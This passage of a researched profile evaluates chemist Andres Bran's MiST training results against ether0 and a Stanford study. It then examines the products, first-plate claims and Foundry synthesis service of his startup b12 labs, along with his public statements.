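|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.97 | 12.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.8% |
| After 2.9 billion tokens | 1.67 | 14.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 45.6% |
| After 1 billion more | 1.74 | 30.1% | 25.2% | 65.7% | 38.2% |
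| After reinforcement learning on that task | 0.89 to 1.73 | 63.9% | 29.8% | 65.2% | 67.4% |

The paper's headline gains, from 10.9% to 63.9% on reaction naming and from 40.6% to 67.4% on inorganic material generation, compare the original 3-billion-parameter model with the trained 7-billion-parameter one. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.1% and 40.8%, so comparing models of the same size makes little difference. Reaction naming is a choice between ten categories, so both original models were close to guessing.

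Reinforcement learning greatly improved reaction naming and material generation. It added little to product prediction and nothing to name conversion, which the previous stage had taught directly. When the researchers used reinforcement learning for product prediction without the earlier stages, accuracy stayed at zero. This is good evidence for latent solvability, at least in models this small.

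The symbolic competence score is less well supported as a forecasting tool. Scores before reinforcement learning correlated with later accuracy at 0.64 for product prediction and 0.60 for name conversion, and Bran and colleagues conclude that a model needs a score above 1.5. That threshold comes from variants of just two related models. Training the smaller one on inorganic materials also cut its score to 0.12, but it still converted about half of the names to SMILES correctly, so a model with a low score can evidently still write SMILES in some cases.

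Bran and colleagues acknowledge that the score works poorly for inorganic materials, and that their tasks cover only a small part of chemistry. The rewards mainly check agreement with a known answer, so they don't discourage implausible or unsafe suggestions. MiST raised the smaller model's overall score on ChemBench, a broad test of chemical knowledge, from 35% to 45%, but the model scored only 26% on toxicity and safety questions.

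### The comparison with ether0

In June 2025, White's team at FutureHouse had reported what looks like the opposite result. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) introduced ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model, and showed that it could learn to reason about chemistry "without additional domain pretraining". White and Rodriques jointly supervised the work.

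To build ether0, the team first fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on 14,021 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Many of these examples contained wrong answers, because they were meant to teach the style of reasoning and the format of the answers. The team then used reinforcement learning on 640,730 problems, training seven specialist models and combining what these had learned into one model. Ether0 reached 70% accuracy at predicting reaction products after 46,000 examples, while Schwaller's Molecular Transformer scored 64.1% on the same test after training on nearly 480,000.

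The two results are compatible. MiST claims that a model needs certain abilities before reinforcement learning, and a model may already have them. Bran and colleagues measured a symbolic competence score of 2.32 for Mistral-24B, far above their threshold and higher than either Qwen model reached after the extra chemistry training. Size alone does not explain this, because the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored only 1.09. The tasks also differ. ether0 was trained mainly on organic molecules, and Narayanan and colleagues did not expect it to do well on inorganic tasks, such as generating crystal structures.

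This explanation is plausible, but Bran and colleagues made the comparison after ether0 had succeeded. A fairer test would be to take a large model with a low score, train it the same way as ether0, and see whether it fails.

### Evidence from Stanford

An October 2026 study from Stanford University provides independent evidence on the underlying idea, although it tested neither MiST nor ether0. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained two newer Qwen models to predict reaction products. Each model learned first from worked explanations by a stronger model, Kimi K3, and then from its own correct answers.

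The 8-billion-parameter model started at 1.2% accuracy, so it had almost no correct answers of its own to learn from. Learning from Kimi K3's explanations raised its accuracy to 31.0%, and then learning from its own answers raised it to 42.8%. The second stage mostly made the model more consistent. In a repeated-sampling test, its single-attempt accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only about 4. This fits Bran's view that such training amplifies answers a model can already produce.

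The 27-billion-parameter model's score rose from 26.3% to 79.0% after training on the explanations alone, and further training produced no measurable improvement. It did about as well as Claude Opus 5, at 78.7%, and better than GPT-6 Astra, at 63.0%, though neither had special training for the test. The explanations covered only 40,000 reactions, so a capable starting model may not need billions of extra tokens of chemistry.

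Aneesh and colleagues also found that the smaller model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers when told, without evidence, that they were wrong. It abandoned only 3% to 6% when asked neutrally to review them. The criticism rarely helped it fix real mistakes, and the loss of accuracy more than doubled over the course of training. The researchers did not repeat this test on the larger model. The main MiST results measure only accuracy, which does not capture this weakness, so it is unknown whether the MiST models share it.

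## b12 labs and his public statements, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Bran and Zlatko Jončev founded b12 labs to turn Bran's research on chemistry agents into a business. They had met at LIAC, where Bran was a doctoral student and Jončev a postdoctoral researcher. They applied to Y Combinator after some of its partners visited the EPFL campus. The company joined the Summer 2025 batch, with Jončev as chief executive and Bran as chief technology officer.

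Jončev had built and optimised hardware at Chemspeed, which makes laboratory robots, and had worked as a medicinal chemist at Roche. According to b12, he is also a three-time national chemistry olympiad champion. He and Bran have continued to publish together, and EPFL listed b12 as a contributor to the Synthegy paper.

b12 is still tiny. Y Combinator put its staff at two in April 2026 and three in November. The first employee named on b12 labs' *b12 Team* is Adriana Faraone, a research scientist who specialises in organic synthesis. Almost everything public about the company's products and customers comes from the company itself.

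It is unclear whether Bran has finished his doctorate. He called himself a PhD student on Bluesky in November 2025 and still listed the degree as ongoing in April 2026, though such profiles are often out of date. His Y Combinator biography lists "PhD at EPFL", which could mean that he completed the degree or only that he studied for it there. EPFL's list of chemistry theses, *EDCH Published theses*, had no entry for him in late April 2026, but it included two 2025 theses by other students of Schwaller, one by ChemCrow co-author Oliver Schilter. Web searches for a thesis by Bran in EPFL's online repository also found nothing. He may have submitted one since.

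### Software for laboratory robots

b12's first products were for laboratories that already owned robots. In its 2025 launch text, on an earlier version of its Y Combinator profile, the company called itself a "chemistry copilot" and compared its software to GPS. It said that most laboratory robots were hard to use and that engineers who could program them were hard to find. Its agents would design an experiment from a request in ordinary language and write the code for the robot.

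An undated launch post by b12 labs describes three tools. Synthesis Expert plans how to make a molecule, Plate Designer chooses the conditions to test, and Automation Copilot turns the plan into instructions for a robot. The company says the tools work with equipment from manufacturers including Chemspeed, Unchained Labs and Opentrons, and that laboratories without robots can use the plans too.

Plate Designer helps chemists choose which reaction conditions to test. Chemists often know which reaction they want but not which conditions will make it work. The result may depend on the solvent, the base, and the ligand, a molecule that attaches to a metal catalyst and changes how it behaves. Chemists can test combinations of these on a plate, a tray of small wells that each hold a separate reaction. Testing every combination of four ligands, four solvents and three bases takes 48 wells, which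 a robot can fill much more easily than a person can. With more options, the combinations soon outnumber the wells, so someone has to choose which to try. b12's agent makes this choice using the customer's data, published chemistry and b12's own data.

The overall design is close to ChemCrow's, but the commercial version must work with many kinds of robot instead of one. Bran's Y Combinator biography says that "integration and human operability is the hidden demon nobody talks about".

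### Full conversion on the first plate

The company's most important claim is that its software finds good reaction conditions quickly. Jončev told the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) in April 2026 that, in a pilot with a major pharmaceutical company, the system had achieved full conversion on its first plate design across several complex types of reaction. He said this cut weeks of work to days. Bran said in the same interview that a chemist might traditionally need 8 to 12 rounds to optimise a reaction. b12 sponsored the interview, and AIChE states that it reflects the company's views.

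Full conversion means all the starting material has reacted, but some of it may have formed unintended products. If 100 molecules of starting material react and 60 become the intended product, the conversion is 100% and the yield is 60%. Chemists usually care about yield. In a post about SLAS 2026, a laboratory automation conference in Boston, b12 labs (2026) claimed yields of "up to 99%" on the first plate with some customers and partners. That is a best result, and the post gives no average.

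The comparison with 8 to 12 rounds is also hard to interpret. A chemist who tries one set of conditions per round runs about ten reactions in total, whereas a single plate can contain dozens. Finishing in one round still saves time, but part of the saving would come from running reactions in parallel, which any well-designed plate allows. To measure what the agent adds, b12 would need to compare the agent's plates with ones that experienced chemists designed for the same reactions.

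The company has not published the data behind either claim, including which reactions it tested, how many wells it used and how many first plates failed. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claims, which deserve much less weight than the results in Bran's papers. Pharmaceutical companies often keep such work confidential, so the lack of data is not a sign that the claims are false.

The SLAS post contrasts the software with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of some experiments, uses it to choose the next ones, and repeats. b12 says its agent finds the best conditions "in one shot" from knowledge of the reaction. The company has since recruited Victor Sabanza Gil, who worked on Bayesian optimisation during his doctorate at EPFL. The hire suggests that b12 expects some reactions to need more than one plate. An agent could choose the first plate, and a statistical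 model could then improve on it.

The November version of b12's Y Combinator profile also omits an April 2026 claim that the company was publishing "a groundbreaking paper in Nature" about its AI's ability to plan chemical recipes. Synthegy, which fits the description, came out in *Matter* a week after the April version, but b12 has not said whether that was the paper it meant.

### The Foundry

During 2026 b12 began making molecules for clients as well as selling software. Its draft home page from April, *AI-Powered Chemical Synthesis*, may never have gone public. It offered to design and run a plate of experiments from $8,000, excluding the main starting materials, and to make complex molecules at a price that depended on the work. The live home page in June, *AI Powered Automation For Labs*, still promoted only software. The company says it opened its synthesis service, b12 Foundry, that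 summer.

A client sends the structure of a molecule or describes an experiment. b12's agents plan the synthesis and design experiments for the hardest steps, and robots carry them out in a partner's laboratory. The client receives the compound and all the results, including those of failed reactions, and owns everything. b12 does not yet have its own laboratory but plans to set one up in the San Francisco Bay Area.

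The company justifies the Foundry by arguing that AI models can now design a molecule in seconds, while a chemist may need weeks to make it. Suppliers' catalogues consist largely of molecules made with simple, reliable reactions, so a research team may have to test a related molecule that is easier to make than the one it wanted. Before he started the company, Bran made a similar point in an article introducing his 2023 review with Schwaller, where he called chemical synthesis the main bottleneck in drug development.

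The failed reactions may be valuable because chemists mostly publish successful reactions, so models trained on the literature have few examples of failures. A laboratory that records every attempt could help fill this gap, but b12 says the results belong to the client, which may limit its use of them to improve its own system.

b12's software was originally meant to make robots easy for customers to use, but a Foundry client never has to use one. The move is a sensible way to reach companies with no automation, and clients can judge the result by testing what is in the vial. It also makes b12 responsible for the practical work, where many plausible plans fail.

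It is unclear how much of that work is automatic. According to the Foundry's launch post, the agents run every experiment on the robots, but Faraone also "runs the experiments in the Foundry". Both could be true if she prepares materials, supervises the machines and deals with problems, but b12 has not published a breakdown of what people do.

b12 labs says its customers include three large pharmaceutical companies, one of them a repeat customer among the world's top three. It also lists a leading flavour and fragrance company, energy and biotech companies, and universities, and says an AI drug discovery platform has integrated b12's synthesis agent. The launch post names none of these customers. It describes the Foundry as "actively making molecules for clients" but doesn't state how many it has made, how often it succeeds or how long an order takes.

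### Data, usability and the laboratory of 2030

In the AIChE interview, Bran said that most AI approaches treat chemistry as "purely a data scale problem", assuming that data on more reactions will automatically improve performance. He thinks this leaves out, for example, why a chemist would use a protecting group or what to do when a reaction mixture turns into foam. He said b12 aims to use ordinary language to capture such details and train systems to adapt to them.

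His research gives this view some support. A database entry usually records a reaction's reactants, product and yield, while a chemist's explanation also covers why that step belongs in the route. Synthegy used a language model to judge strategy, which conventional software handled poorly despite the many reactions available to it. The foam is a harder case because a model can read about foaming in a chemist's notes, but a robot needs a camera, another sensor or a person to detect it. Bran did not explain how b12 deals with this.

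He seems to be arguing that the field lacks the right kinds of data, especially on reasoning and failure, and that adding more of the usual kind will not make up for this. He still treats data as important. MiST used billions of tokens of chemistry text, and the Foundry sells experimental data.

Bran has consistently emphasized usability in his academic and commercial work. He told EPFL that the user interface "matters a lot" in tools for chemists and that plain language would let them "iterate much faster". At SLAS, which he and Jončev attended, b12 argued that the bottleneck in laboratory automation is now the software and surrounding systems rather than the hardware. Scientists there described expensive machines that required them to learn special programming languages or fit their work to fixed procedures. These accounts are useful, but they come from a company that sells a solution and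 from people who stopped to talk to it.

In March 2025, Bran wrote on Bluesky that language models were "pretty bad at writing molecules" but good at analysing them, which is the idea behind Synthegy. He presented Synthegy at a data and machine learning lunch at ETH Zurich in May. When the final paper came out, he told EPFL that the link between its two halves was "very exciting" because chemists use mechanisms to discover reactions and then use those reactions to make new molecules.

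When AIChE asked Bran about the autonomous chemistry laboratory of 2030, he said that laboratories "will run complex synthesis workflows autonomously" and leave scientists free for more creative work. He did not say how many laboratories would do this or how difficult the syntheses would be, so the forecast will be hard to judge. Jončev added that the field still had to cover more areas of chemistry, connect more kinds of hardware and build trust in fully autonomous systems.

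Trust may be the slowest of these. b12 reported from SLAS that scientists wanted to see a protocol, understand it and adjust it before a robot ran it. But the technology is moving quickly. By the start of December 2026, Google DeepMind and the company Molecule.one had reported inventing and confirming a new chemical process "near-autonomously" in 31 days, according to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*. That makes Bran's forecast look plausible for some well-equipped laboratories, though one process is far from routine use.

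### The claim to have been first

Bran told AIChE that his team's work on ChemCrow was the first demonstration of an AI agent "autonomously" planning and carrying out a synthesis. The ChemCrow paper claims only that it was "one of the first". Bran also made a more modest claim in his earlier article on the 2023 review, where he called the synthesis of DEET a "big milestone" in the use of language models in chemistry.

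The paper's wording is easier to defend than Bran's statement to AIChE. The first preprint on Coscientist, a similar agent, appeared in April 2023, the same month as ChemCrow's, and Bran cited it in that article. His statement might hold under a narrow definition of planning and executing a synthesis, but he did not give one. "Autonomously" is also too strong, because a person had to approve each of ChemCrow's runs on the robot.

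### Misuse and regulation

Searches found no statement by Bran, speaking for himself, about misuse, AI safety or regulation. The AIChE interview included no question on these subjects, and his article on the 2023 review does not discuss them. The ChemCrow paper discusses risks, but he wrote it with five other people. Neither the paper nor the absence of a statement is evidence of his personal views.

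Screening requests for dangerous substances is now a practical matter for Bran's company, b12, because its Foundry makes compounds to order. ChemCrow did this screening automatically, but the Foundry's launch post does not mention whether b12 does.
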